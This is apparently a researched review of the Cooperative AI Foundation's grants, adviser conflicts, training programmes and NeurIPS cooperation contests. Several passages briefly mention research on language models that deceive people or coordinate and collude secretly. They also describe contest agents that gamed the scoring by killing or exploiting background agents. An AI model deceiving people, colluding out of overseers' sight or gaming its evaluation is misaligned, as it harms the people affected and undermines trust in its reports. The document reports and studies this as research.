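In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation received a little more than 350 applications and funded three of them, fewer than 1%, according to its report for that year. The three grants came to £657,000, and the foundation had asked for revisions to two more proposals worth about £170,000.

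The three were probably Michael Wellman and Mithun Chakraborty's project at Michigan, Max Kleiman-Weiner's at Washington and Doshi-Velez's at Harvard. The 2024 accounts show awards to those three universities, and the amounts match these grants at about $1.26 to the pound.

The Cooperative AI Foundation had money left over, although such a low success rate usually means that a funder has too little for the good proposals it receives. The three grants used only 42% of the £1.57 million it had been ready to commit. Fellowships and other small awards, which the plan also allowed for, brought the total to 65%.

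The foundation published its own explanation that December in *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024). Cecilia Elena Tilli, who ran the grant programme, wrote that a large majority of the proposals were out of scope and that many of the rest did not match the foundation's priorities. She blamed the foundation, which had deliberately kept the scope broad, for failing to explain what it wanted. If four in five applications were out of scope, about 70 remained, and three awards would be a success rate of about 4%, which is still low but much less surprising.

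Poor communication was only part of the problem. The foundation also struggled to turn promising ideas into fundable projects. It funded one of the three proposals after a revision and accepted the other two with conditions, so a process that could only accept or reject would have funded none of them. Several applicants it rejected with encouragement never reapplied. Others, whose proposals were unlikely to succeed in any form, took their feedback as encouragement and applied again.

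The process also took a lot of time, partly because staff passed on proposals they were unsure about, leaving reviewers to assess weak applications. The advisers had other jobs, and the foundation sometimes had to find substitutes. Because different people took part each time, they had little chance to learn from earlier rounds, and nobody was directly accountable for the decisions.

For 2025 the foundation listed specific research areas and split applications into two stages. Applicants first send a proposal of up to two pages. A small number then write a full proposal, receive reviewers' comments and can revise it before the decision. Staff now make the recommendations, while advisers check the shortlist and can add their own. The foundation planned two rounds a year instead of four. It accepted that it would wrongly reject a few good ideas at the start in order to use about 40% less staff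 and reviewer time in the early stages.

The foundation rejects proposals more readily even though it is short of good ones. Tilli argues that exceptional proposals are easy to spot and that reviewers can do more good by improving the strongest few than by searching the rest. This is plausible, given how the foundation arrived at its three grants in 2024. But two-page proposals may favour applicants who already know the foundation's vocabulary, and a list of areas can miss good ideas that nobody at the foundation has thought of. The foundation partly allows for this by inviting suggestions for new areas.

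An early-career track offers up to £100,000 for a year's work, mainly by one person. The foundation considers the benefit to the researcher's career as well as the merits of the project. It expected most applicants to be within two or three years of their doctorate but allowed for slightly more senior people. Hatz, who received the first such grant, was already an associate professor leading a working group.

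By July 2025 the foundation had reported seven grants for projects starting that year, though it had not yet published details of four of them. This was up from three in 2024, but several of the new grants were small. The planned second round apparently did not happen, since the foundation's website still listed 18 January as the latest research-grant deadline in autumn 2025. The next large opportunity was the joint fund of June 2026, through which the foundation and its partners offered up to $1 million per project, with awards due that autumn.

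### Where the money went

The table lists the seventeen grants that the foundation had described by July 2025. Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists twelve of them, and the foundation's July 2025 update adds five. The foundation's blog index lists a further update from April 2026. The dates in the table are project dates, and some projects started the year after the foundation approved them.

| Dates | Recipient | Main subject | Amount |
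|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2025 | Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | Game theory | $500,000 |
| 2021–2023 | Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | Multi-agent learning | £166,370 |
| 2023 | Akbir Khan, University College London | Multi-agent learning | £10,000 |
| 2023–2024 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | Multi-agent learning | $134,175 |
| 2023–2025 | Joseph Halpern, Cornell | Game theory | $123,682 |
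| 2023–2025 | Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | Multi-agent learning | €172,000 |
| 2023–2025 | Natasha Jaques, Washington, and Sergey Levine, Berkeley | Language models | $450,000 |
| 2024 | Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard | Multi-agent learning | $140,000 |
| 2024–2025 | Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | Human cooperation | $233,264 |
| 2024–2025 | Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | Human cooperation | $500,000 |
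| 2024–2025 | Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | Multi-agent learning | $150,974 |
| 2024–2026 | Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, Michigan | Language models | $347,424 |
| 2024–2026 | Max Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | Language models | $293,574 |
| 2024–2027 | Finale Doshi-Velez, Harvard | Human cooperation | $213,707 |
| 2025 | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | Conflict and security | SEK 373,000 |
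| 2025–2026 | Sophia Hatz, Uppsala | Conflict and security | SEK 639,830 |
| 2025–2026 | Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | Language models | £74,344 |

At approximate exchange rates, projects on language models received about $1.2 million, those on human cooperation $950,000, multi-agent learning $820,000, game theory $620,000, and conflict and security $100,000. Several projects could fit more than one category. The Michigan project, for example, measures cooperation in both language-model agents and agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning.

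The foundation's funding shifted toward language models as the technology developed. Both projects that started in 2021 were in game theory or multi-agent learning, and the first language-model grant was for a project starting in 2023. No new game-theory project appears after 2023, although game theory still underlies much of the other work.

### Four projects in detail

**Negotiation in language models.** Jaques and Levine set out to build a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for how language models cooperate when they talk with people. It was to cover negotiation, deception, modelling other agents and moral reasoning. They hoped it would help others defend against deceptive models and design better ways to reach agreement in conversation. Negotiation skill is commercially valuable, so it is harder to argue that this research is neglected than that Halpern's is. A company might well train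 a model to negotiate better prices, but it has less reason to publish a test of how often its model deceives people. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* came partly out of the Social Reinforcement Lab, which Jaques runs, but does not specify what each of its many funders paid for.

**Judging help and hindrance.** Gerstenberg and Sadigh study how people decide whether one agent has helped or hindered another. Suppose a robot moves a box out of the way of someone walking to a door. Their method simulates the scene without the robot. If the person would have reached the door anyway, the robot made no difference, however good its intentions. They hypothesise that people's judgements depend both on this causal role and on what the robot's actions reveal about its intentions. They test this by comparing the model's judgements with those of human participants, using increasingly capable agents. An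 AI system with a good model of these judgements could avoid getting in people's way by mistake. It could also learn to look helpful without being so, which makes this another dual-use ability.

Barfuss studies when learning agents start to cooperate even though their designers didn't intend it. He uses public good games, a standard model for problems such as climate change. Suppose ten players have one coin each and can put it in a shared pot, which is tripled and divided equally among them. If everyone contributes, each player gets three coins. But a player gets back only 0.3 of a coin for each coin they contribute, so a selfish player keeps theirs, and if everyone is selfish, each ends up with one. With a hundred players, the return falls to 0.03. Barfuss treats the learners as a complex system, in which each agent changes the group's behaviour and the group changes what each agent learns.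 By December 2024, the project's paper *Collective Cooperative Intelligence* was forthcoming in the journal *PNAS*.

**Acting for a group.** Procaccia wants an AI system to serve several people who disagree. The system infers what each person values from their behaviour, then looks for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that is good for the group. If it simply adds up everyone's benefits, its choice can depend on the scale used to record each person's values. Suppose policy X is worth 9 to Ann and 1 to Ben, while policy Y is worth 4 to each. X has the higher sum, 10 against 8. If the system had recorded Ben's values on a scale ten times larger, the sums would be 19 and 44, and the system would choose Y, although nobody's wishes had changed.

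One of Procaccia's two solutions is Nash welfare, which multiplies the values instead. Y then wins by 16 to 9 on the original scale and by 160 to 90 on the new one. Changing one person's scale multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so it cannot change the ranking. This matters because behaviour shows which options people prefer, but often not how strong one person's preferences are compared with another's. Nash welfare still needs a zero point for each person, which behaviour may not reveal either. Procaccia's other solution, voting, uses only each person's ranking of the options, so it avoids that problem but ignores how much they care.

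Tilli (2025) acknowledges in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many of the foundation's research projects had not finished and that it was too early to judge their long-term effects. Most were due to end in 2025 or 2026.

### Advisers who receive grants

Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques, three of the seven advisers listed on the foundation's website in autumn 2025, had also received grants from it. Their grants, including Jaques's joint grant with Levine, add up to about $1.15 million, or 31% of the published total. The website also lists Khan, another grantee, as an affiliate.

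The order of events makes this less worrying. Conitzer's and Foerster's laboratories received their grants in the foundation's first period, and Jaques's project began in 2023. The foundation spent that year building an informal circle of advisers and planned to give some of them official roles in 2024. So the grants probably came before the titles, and the foundation seems to have recruited its advisers partly from people whose work it already supported. Advisers could still have influenced grant decisions informally before they had titles.

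The greater risk came in 2024, when advisers sat on the committee that made the final recommendations and could have favoured a colleague or rejected a rival, perhaps without meaning to. The foundation does not tell applicants who reviewed their proposals. This common practice helps reviewers speak freely, but it also prevents applicants from pointing out conflicts of interest. Connections are hard to avoid in a field this small. Kleiman-Weiner, one of the likely 2024 grantees, works at the same university as Jaques, though there is no sign that Jaques took part in the funding decision.

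Under the rules for 2025, staff and trustees cannot apply for grants, but advisers, affiliates and contractors can. The foundation promises that external reviewers will "play an important role" in assessing their applications. The published rule does not require the reviewers' approval for a grant or specify when an adviser must withdraw from a discussion. The accounts for 2024 report no transactions with related parties, but that term normally covers trustees, senior managers and people close to them, so grants to advisers might not be counted.

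The foundation moved recommendations from advisers to staff mainly to improve consistency and accountability, but the change probably also reduced the risk more than the rule on external reviewers did. However, it again left decisions to very few people, which can lead to bias, a problem the committee of advisers was meant to solve. The trustees provide a further check by deciding on grants above £50,000.

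Banning advisers from applying would remove the conflict, but the foundation would then have to choose between funding some of the field's leading researchers and taking their advice. *Coopshift* (2026), an October paper from Conitzer's group on cooperation among language models, still acknowledges financial support from both the foundation and its donor. As a less restrictive safeguard, the foundation could publish, with each grant to an adviser, how many external reviewers supported it and who withdrew from the decision.

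## Workshops, summer schools and fellowships

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) works to build the field by connecting researchers who already work on relevant problems, mainly through workshops and retreats, and by recruiting new ones, mainly through schools, fellowships and a course. Connecting researchers succeeds if it leads to joint research that would not have happened otherwise, and recruitment succeeds if people who would have chosen another subject join the field and stay.

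### The NeurIPS workshops

The first cooperative AI workshop took place online on 12 December 2020 at the NeurIPS conference, before the foundation existed. The programme on the foundation's website includes all six people who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary published five months later (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2020). Bachrach and Hadfield welcomed the audience, Dafoe and Graepel gave the opening remarks, Larson sat on the panel and Horvitz closed the day.

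The five keynote speakers came from several disciplines. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who studies conflict and cooperation between states, distinguished playing a game from designing one. Peter Stone of the University of Texas spoke about teams of agents that must work together without coordinating beforehand, and Hadfield discussed the norms that support cooperation. The organisers accepted 26 papers and gave awards to four.

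The second workshop, on 14 December 2021, was also online, and this time the foundation sponsored it alongside DeepMind. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021), the organisers were Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques, Jakob Foerster, Kalesha Bullard and Noam Brown. They accepted 35 papers, again with four awards, and chose two themes. The first, incentives, covered how to build agents that do well when interests partly conflict and that encourage others to cooperate. The second, coordination, covered how agents that already want to cooperate can settle on conventions, a language and a division of labour, even with partners they have never met. A mentoring scheme offered early-stage doctoral students feedback from a senior researcher on a paper they planned to submit.

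Conflicting interests got less attention than the incentives theme suggests. None of the eight prize-winning papers from the two years is mainly about a mixed-motive setting. The 2020 winners included a method for dividing work among cooks in a shared kitchen, and a household assistant that watches a person and then helps. One of the 2021 winners dealt with a team playing against an opponent with completely opposed interests. The workshops did accept papers on bargaining, as well as one on agents that disagree about norms, whose authors included Dafoe and the future trustee Jesse Clifton. The foundation's later grant rules favoured conflicting objectives and ruled out most work on coordination between complete strangers.

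Of the seventeen research grants the foundation had described by July 2025, eight went to projects with at least one leader who took part in the workshops as a speaker, organiser or author. Those eight grants came to about $2.5 million, two-thirds of the total. Wolfram Barfuss, who led another funded project, had spoken in the foundation's online seminar series in May 2022. The events may have helped the foundation find people to fund, but many of these researchers were already prominent, so the organisers and the foundation may have picked the same people for that reason.

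### Workshops on institutions, and the retreats

The foundation returned to NeurIPS with contests in 2023 and 2024, while its workshops shifted their focus to human institutions. In April 2023, the foundation and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on collective decision-making, brought together about 25 people from universities and companies. The foundation reports that the meeting led to a website of project proposals on AI for institutions.

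In July 2026 the foundation and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, held a workshop in Seoul alongside ICML, another large machine-learning conference. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), about fifty people came, including builders of tools for public deliberation. They discussed examples including Team Mirai, a Japanese political party with a chatbot that questions citizens about a problem and drafts a policy proposal. The party's legislators may put the proposal forward if enough people support it.

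At the end, participants voted on 33 statements. The prediction with the most support was that most of today's AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives. Some of the participants build such tools. The prediction fits the server example, in which better communication leaves the payoffs unchanged.

The retreats are for senior researchers. About 30 attended in July 2023 and 38 in June 2024, when the foundation held the retreat in Santa Cruz, California. The 2025 retreat considered how AI could help people cooperate and, judging by the title of a post on the foundation's blog, what success would look like.

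The Cooperative AI Foundation's circle of advisers grew through conversations at the 2023 retreat. In a survey after the 2024 retreat, most respondents told the foundation that the event had led to new projects or collaborations. The foundation does not name any of these projects or collaborations in its report for that year, so outsiders cannot check what they produced.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024) describes some of the discussions at Santa Cruz. Participants saw a need for ways to identify AI agents and track their behaviour, and for safety tests that involve several agents at once. They also considered using an AI mediator when negotiators would lose face by offering a compromise.

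Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 and a buyer will pay up to 80. Each tells the mediator its limit in confidence, and the mediator proposes 70. If the limits had not overlapped, the mediator would have erased both figures. This keeps both sides from losing face, but they still disagree about the price. If the seller claims a limit of 70, the proposed price rises to 75. If the seller claims 75 and the buyer claims 65, they miss a deal that would have benefited both.

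### Four summer schools

The summer school began in 2023 to bring new people into the field, but by 2026 it was mainly for people already in it.

| School | People | Intended for | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 50 | Promising early-career researchers | Fundamentals of cooperative AI research |
| 2024, Santa Cruz | 46 | Junior researchers fairly new to the field | Basic knowledge and skills |
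| 2025, Marlow, England | Over 65 | Students and early-career professionals from several disciplines | Foundations and current research |
| 2026, Toronto | 45 | Early-career people already working in or studying the field | Research priorities, institutions, language-model agents and project work |

In 2024 most of the students had just started a doctorate or hoped to start one soon. The Cooperative AI Foundation still promised a "firm grounding" in the field in *Summer School 2025* (2025), but the teaching at Marlow ranged widely. According to the foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025), Vincent Conitzer and Kate Larson taught game theory, Audrey Tang and Ariel Procaccia spoke about democratic decisions, and Christian Schroeder de Witt covered the security of interacting agents. Nora Ammann of ARIA, a British government research agency, discussed gradual disempowerment, the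 risk that people slowly lose their part in decisions even without a sudden leap in AI.

Michael Wellman addressed a basic problem in testing agents, which is that an agent's score depends on the other agents in the test, and they may be adapting too. His approach, meta-game analysis, treats each trained agent as a possible move in a larger game. Researchers run the agents against one another, put the results in a payoff table like the one for the server example, and look for equilibria. They can then see which agents a user would still want to deploy once other users had also chosen well.

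Participants also worked in teams on practical problems. *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (Chacon-Chamorro, 2025) describes a group that proposed measuring an agent's truthfulness by the relevant information it leaves out. This is difficult because a test has to distinguish strategic omissions from those made for safety or by accident.

The Toronto school expected more of its students. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2026* (2026) asked applicants for a recent writing sample on cooperative AI or a closely related topic. A thoughtful blog post was enough, and the foundation directed people with nothing to submit to its online course. Projects took up the second half of the five days, a larger share than in earlier years. Teams wrote research proposals, worked out how the research could lead to practical benefits, and looked for weaknesses in their plans.

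The 2026 summer school also had less introductory game theory than before, though democratic deliberation remained on the programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) describes sessions on why language-model agents fail to cooperate, how AI systems could follow the law, and how to choose research problems when new AI capabilities may change which ones matter.

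Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, taught the problem of equilibrium selection. Two agents dividing ten units can settle on almost any split if both expect it, but they may expect different splits and end up in conflict. One response is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and may make everyone better off, whichever equilibrium the agents would have chosen.

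For example, suppose two agents would lose 5 each if they fought over a resource. Their principals tell them to make the same demands as before, but to replace any fight with a symbolic one in which each agent loses 1. Every peaceful outcome stays the same and a fight does less damage, so neither side is worse off. This works only if both agents keep bargaining as though they would lose 5 in a fight. Otherwise the smaller loss could make them more aggressive.

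Oesterheld and Conitzer had presented a paper on this idea at the 2020 workshop. The winning project in Toronto explored whether changing the information available to agents could produce similar improvements. The project is a small example of younger researchers taking up an idea from established ones, though they may not have learned of it through the school, since one of the winners, Nathaniel Sauerberg, had previously been a visiting scholar at Conitzer's laboratory.

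### The PhD fellowship

The foundation chose 16 doctoral fellows for 2025 and 14 for 2026. The first cohort had eight fully funded "scholars" and eight "affiliates" with other benefits. Under the 2026 terms, every fellow gets annual budgets for conferences, computing and other costs, travel funding for the foundation's events, and access to its researchers and advisers. Scholars also get up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years.

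The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications, 35% more than for the first cohort. But the foundation's report for 2024 and Tilli's summary of its impact report both give 150 applications for the first cohort, which would make the increase 60%.

The 35% comes from a different count of applications for the first cohort. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) gives 177, and 240 is 35.6% more. None of these documents explains the gap between 150 and 177, though the lower figure may leave out incomplete or ineligible applications. Applications rose substantially on either count, and the share of applicants who won a place fell from 9–11% to about 6%.

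The foundation found good students more easily than good research proposals. Its staff judged 30% of the first fellowship applications, or about 45 of 150, relevant and high-quality, but only eight people got full funding. The foundation recorded £278,142 for the fellowships in 2024, while its reserves grew by more than twice that amount. It could probably have paid for more scholars, although some affiliates may already have had enough money from their universities.

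The second cohort may have included fewer full awards. The foundation says its 2026 scholars were in the top 1% of applicants, and 1% of 240 applicants is only two or three people.

Most of the new fellows' projects are about several agents or several people. One fellow plans to study the internal circuits that let agents coordinate secretly. Another is building a test environment with decoy agents that probe whether others are willing to collude.

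At least 12 of the first 16 fellows and nine of the next 14 described themselves as doctoral students when the foundation announced them. The fellowship is therefore more likely to affect what these students study, how much time they have for it and whether they stay in the field than whether they do a doctorate.

Six of the first 16 fellows named a supervisor who had received a research grant from the foundation, compared with three of the next 14. The programme may have begun to reach beyond laboratories the foundation already supported, though the numbers are small. One of the first fellows, Chandler Smith, was a research engineer at the foundation. Outside experts helped assess the applications, which offers some protection against favouritism, but the announcement does not identify which fellows received full funding.

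### The online course and partner programmes

Much of the introductory teaching now takes place in the online course. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI* describes eight weeks of study at about five hours a week, including a 90-minute discussion led by someone working in the field. The course starts with game theory, moves on to complex systems of agents and AI for human cooperation, and ends with how research can backfire and how to set priorities. Participants need to be comfortable with academic papers but need little knowledge of the subject. Past participants include a software engineer and a freelance journalist.

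The foundation built the underlying curriculum in 2024 and used parts of it to prepare students for that year's summer school. Impact Academy India used a shorter section of it in its own course on AI safety careers. The curriculum reaches people who cannot travel to a summer school, and costs much less per person than a place at one.

The foundation also pays for places on other organisations' research training programmes. In 2024 it gave £14,533 to PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, and £54,544 to MATS, which pairs trainees with experienced AI safety researchers. For 2025, PIBBSS offered up to six places on a cooperative AI track with the foundation's support.

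The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes some of the research done through these partnerships. Aron Vallinder, a PIBBSS fellow mentored by Edward Hughes, studied when stable norms of cooperation develop in populations of language-model agents. Two MATS trainees, Jinyeop Song and Zora Che, worked with Max Kleiman-Weiner. Song developed a way to measure the power of language-model agents, and Che tested how accurately models judge their own knowledge and predict what other models know.

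The largest partner programme took place in Cape Town from January to April 2026. AI Safety South Africa ran it, and the foundation provided funding and research oversight. The foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that ten fellows took part, about 1% of applicants. They came from countries including South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil, and their mentors included Conitzer, Kleiman-Weiner and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind.

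Funding, more than the number of applicants, limited the size of the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship. In an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025), the organisers reported over 1,000 applicants and room for 15 fellows but funding for only six. They wanted 12 to 15, and the University of Cape Town advertised 12 places in *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025). Each fellow cost about $20,500, nearly half of it for a stipend. The foundation pledged $100,000, enough for almost five fellows, on condition that the organisers raised another $35,000, though the organisers expected it to waive this condition.

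The maximum award to one PhD scholar would therefore pay for almost six Cape Town fellows. However, the three-month fellowship gives someone enough time to try out the subject and finish a small project, while a doctoral award can support them long enough to become a specialist.

Akash Kundu's project in Cape Town was about agents that cooperate because they know they make decisions in similar ways. Omer Abead built a framework for testing whether agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low created Habermolt, a system in which an AI agent learns a user's views and argues for them in online debates. The user can read and correct what the agent writes.

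### Where the participants went

After the 2024 summer school, 74% of attendees (34 people, if all 46 answered) reported that it had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. This is reasonable evidence that they valued the school, but weak evidence that it changed their careers. They had already chosen to spend four days on the subject, and some would probably have entered the field anyway. They were also answering the organisation that ran the event, and their enthusiasm may have faded afterwards.

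The foundation's reports for 2023 and 2024 mostly cover how well it carried out its activities, and contain no figures on participants' later jobs, degrees or publications. PIBBSS (2026) lists Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard among the places where its past fellows have gone, but the list covers all its tracks and gives no numbers.

The foundation's announcements name enough people to trace some careers. Che's shows perhaps the clearest move towards the field. After research on the robustness of language models, watermarking and fairness, Che studied groups of models in the MATS project and became a PhD fellow in 2025. Claude Formanek, a fellow in the same cohort, later worked as research manager for the Cape Town programme, where Ratip Emin Berker, also a 2025 fellow, was an assistant mentor. The campaigning website Change.org hired the Habermolt team within months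 of the Cape Town fellowship, a rare sign of practical use outside research.

Other participants had begun work in the field before the foundation supported them. Rachel Freedman, a 2025 PhD fellow, co-wrote one of the prize-winning papers at the 2020 workshop. Hannah Erlebach, from the same cohort, had already helped develop Welfare Diplomacy, the game that Eugene Vinitsky planned to use in his funded project. Their fellowships may have helped them continue in the field but did not bring them into it.

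Some people took part in more than one programme. Eight people won prizes or honourable mentions at the Toronto school, and six of them had been PhD fellows or Cape Town fellows. This is encouraging evidence that people stay involved, but it also means that adding the roughly 200 places at the four summer schools to the fellowship places would count some people more than once in an estimate of how many the foundation has trained. The announcements feature people who are still active, so they are likely to miss those who left.

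The foundation could test the summer school's effect much better with records it should already have. The school gets far more applications than it can accept, so the foundation could compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. If 60% of those admitted and 30% of those rejected still worked on cooperation problems three years later, the school would probably have made a large difference. If the figure were 60% for both groups, the foundation would be good at choosing committed people but have little effect on whether they stayed. The 2023 students reached the three-year mark in 2026.

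## The NeurIPS contests of 2023 and 2024

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) helped run research contests at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 and 2024. In a research contest, many teams attempt the same task and are ranked by the same score, so researchers can compare methods they would otherwise have tested on different games. Contests also attract newcomers, who can try the subject for a few months without a grant or a supervisor.

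The 2023 contest was for agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the 2024 contest was for language-model agents. The first call for entries, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* (2023), emphasised technical progress and agreement on how to measure cooperation. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* (2025), the main aim of the second contest was to build a community of researchers working on cooperation among language models, and producing better agents was a secondary aim.

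### Why cooperation is hard to score

As Michael Wellman taught at the 2025 summer school, an agent's score depends on the other agents in the test. The table shows the totals that three simple agents would score against three kinds of partner over ten rounds of the server game, with the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0). A "retaliator" cooperates until the other side defects, then defects in every remaining round.

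| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner is a retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defects | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Retaliator | 30 | 9 | 30 |

The choice of partners strongly affects who wins a contest. With one partner of each kind, the constant defector wins with 74 points, ahead of the retaliator with 69 and the constant cooperator with 60. If the organisers add a second retaliating partner, the retaliator wins with 99 points, the cooperator scores 90 and the defector comes last with 88.

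An agent's rank in a live contest can also depend on the pool of opponents. In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) describe an agent they entered in GLEE, a competition in which agents bargain, trade and persuade in a shared pool of agents and people. On 28 August 2026 it ranked 11th of 460 in bargaining. It rose to fourth the next day and finished 96th of 488 the day after, although its bargaining policy had not changed. The ratings of their four other agents rose and fell with it, which suggests that changes in the pool caused the swings.

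### Melting Pot, 2023

Melting Pot is software from Google DeepMind that tests how well agents interact with agents they did not encounter in training. A team trains a group of agents in a game world for as long as it likes. The organisers separately train background agents, each with a particular behaviour. This is easier than training a contestant because the organisers can reward a background agent directly for an in-game event, such as cleaning, and combine several behaviours with simple rules. They test each background agent in 10 to 30 games and reject any that does not behave as intended.

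The software then puts some of the team's agents into the world with background agents they have never met. In resident mode, the team's agents are the majority and have to cope with a few visitors. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to how the majority behaves. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) points out that organisers can create a new test by changing the background agents, without altering the game.

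The contest used four worlds.

| World | Players | What the players do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Clean a shared river so that apples grow, or leave the cleaning to others |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Plant berries, which ripen faster if most are one colour, though players prefer different colours |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Collect resources that determine whether they cooperate or defect when they meet |
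| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claim walls, and defend their own rooms or invade others |

Players in Clean Up are rewarded only for eating apples, which grow only while the river is clean enough. A player who is cleaning is not eating, so each does best if the others clean, but if nobody cleans, the apples stop growing. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) lists nine practice tests for this game. In one, the team's agents join a population of altruists and can do well simply by eating. In others, they meet free riders, players that take turns, or players that clean only if somebody else does. An agent that always cleans ends up feeding the free riders, and never cleaning may leave it with few apples among players that reciprocate.

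A team's score was the average reward of its own agents across the tests, excluding the background agents' rewards. The organisers rescaled it so that any score above 1 beat the best of the existing methods they used for comparison.

The foundation supported the contest through its grant to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT. Teams competed for $10,000 in prizes, and those from underrepresented groups or without enough computing power could apply for a share of up to $50,000 in computing support. The foundation counts 672 submissions from 117 teams. Trivedi and colleagues report more than 600 participants in over 100 teams, but say that only 73 teams submitted agents in the first phase. The foundation's figure of 117 therefore probably includes teams that signed up but never submitted anything.

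The first phase used 22 tests that teams could inspect. For the next ten days, teams could try their agents on 12 of 51 hidden tests and adjust the agents in response to the scores. The organisers then ran the chosen entries of 23 teams on all 51 tests, with 80 games for each. Eight teams beat the best baseline.

#### How the winning agents played

The winning agents followed hand-written rules rather than learned behavior. Their designers wrote a separate set of rules for each world and refined each set by watching where it failed.

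The team's agents were good at recognising one another. In Territory: Rooms, each began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from the beam that claims walls. Any neighbour that did not perform the sequence had to be a background agent. The team's agents then tried to get background agents within firing range and timed their attacks for the delay after an opponent's shot.

In Clean Up, they lined up along the west wall until the 35th time step. The two nearest the water became cleaners and the others harvested apples. The cleaners switched to harvesting if they saw enough other players in the water. Trivedi and colleagues describe agents that used a similar line-up to get background agents to start cleaning, then ate the apples themselves.

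A team could raise its score by attacking background agents because the score did not count their points. Suppose two of a team's agents share territory worth 90 points with one background agent. If all three divide it equally, each gets 30, and the team scores 30. If the two remove the background agent and split its share, each gets 45, and the team scores 45, although the territory is still worth 90. The organisers found a case much like this in their videos, where two agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

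The contest used the more demanding definition of cooperative intelligence, which includes promoting social welfare, but the score measured only whether agents achieved their own goals. The organisers chose tests in which an agent could score well while helping others, but in some tests it could score higher by harming them.

Other leading teams did train their agents. Whenever any agent ate an apple, one team rewarded the agents that had recently cleaned the river. Another team gave each agent the average of all the agents' rewards during training in Clean Up. Both methods need one trainer to control every agent's rewards, an approach that the foundation largely ruled out in its 2025 call for grant proposals.

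#### What the organisers concluded

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge not planning for hand-written rules, which exploited the scoring more than trained agents did. They also regret ranking teams by overall average, because the top two excelled in some worlds and did very badly in others. In the prisoner's dilemma world, the winner was the weakest of the eight entries they profiled.

Ranking teams separately in each world would have made this harder. Suppose one team scores 2, 2, 0.2 and 0.2 in the four worlds, and another scores 1 in each. The first team has the higher average score, 1.1 to 1. But if it came first in two worlds and last of 23 in the other two, its average rank would be 12th, and a team that came fifth in every world would beat it.

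The organisers also suggested measuring how well the background agents do. Adding their rewards to a team's score would remove much of the reason to attack those agents, but it could also favour submissions that let free riders exploit them. Reporting the two figures side by side would be safer.

### Concordia, 2024

Concordia, also from Google DeepMind, replaces Melting Pot's grid of coloured squares with a story. A language model acts as the Game Master, a role that a person plays in a tabletop role-playing game. The Game Master tells each agent what its character can see, and the agent consults its memory and writes, in ordinary sentences, what the character tries to do. The Game Master then decides whether the attempt succeeds and describes the result. A language model also scores the outcome for each character.

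Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the five worlds of the contest.

| World | Situation | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Fruit merchants negotiate prices over several rounds | Each wants a better price, but both lose if there is no deal |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Each has a favourite but also wants company |
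| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher pay | A strike needs enough workers, but each gives up wages by joining |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Leaders must agree with each other and satisfy their own villagers |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk and then play small games such as chicken and the stag hunt | Talk is free, and breaking a promise can pay |

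Every entry ran on the same small language model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Participants wrote the code around it, which determined what the agent remembered and what it asked the model before acting. Requiring the same model prevented richer teams from winning with a better one. It also meant that the contest compared ways of using one small model and did not measure what language models in general could do.

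Teams developed their agents from mid-September to mid-November 2024. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 hidden scenarios, which used the same five worlds with new times, places, numbers of players and background characters. As in Melting Pot, an entry could be in the majority or the minority. The organisers made a few of the background populations uncooperative to check whether agents could protect themselves.

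The contest drew 197 participants and 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Fifteen of these agents ranked above the best baseline, which the organisers called the rational agent. In its annual report, the Cooperative AI Foundation mentions the fifteen right after the 878 submissions, which makes the success rate look much lower than it was. But when Smith and colleagues allowed for chance and the difficulty of each scenario, only five agents were significantly better than the baseline.

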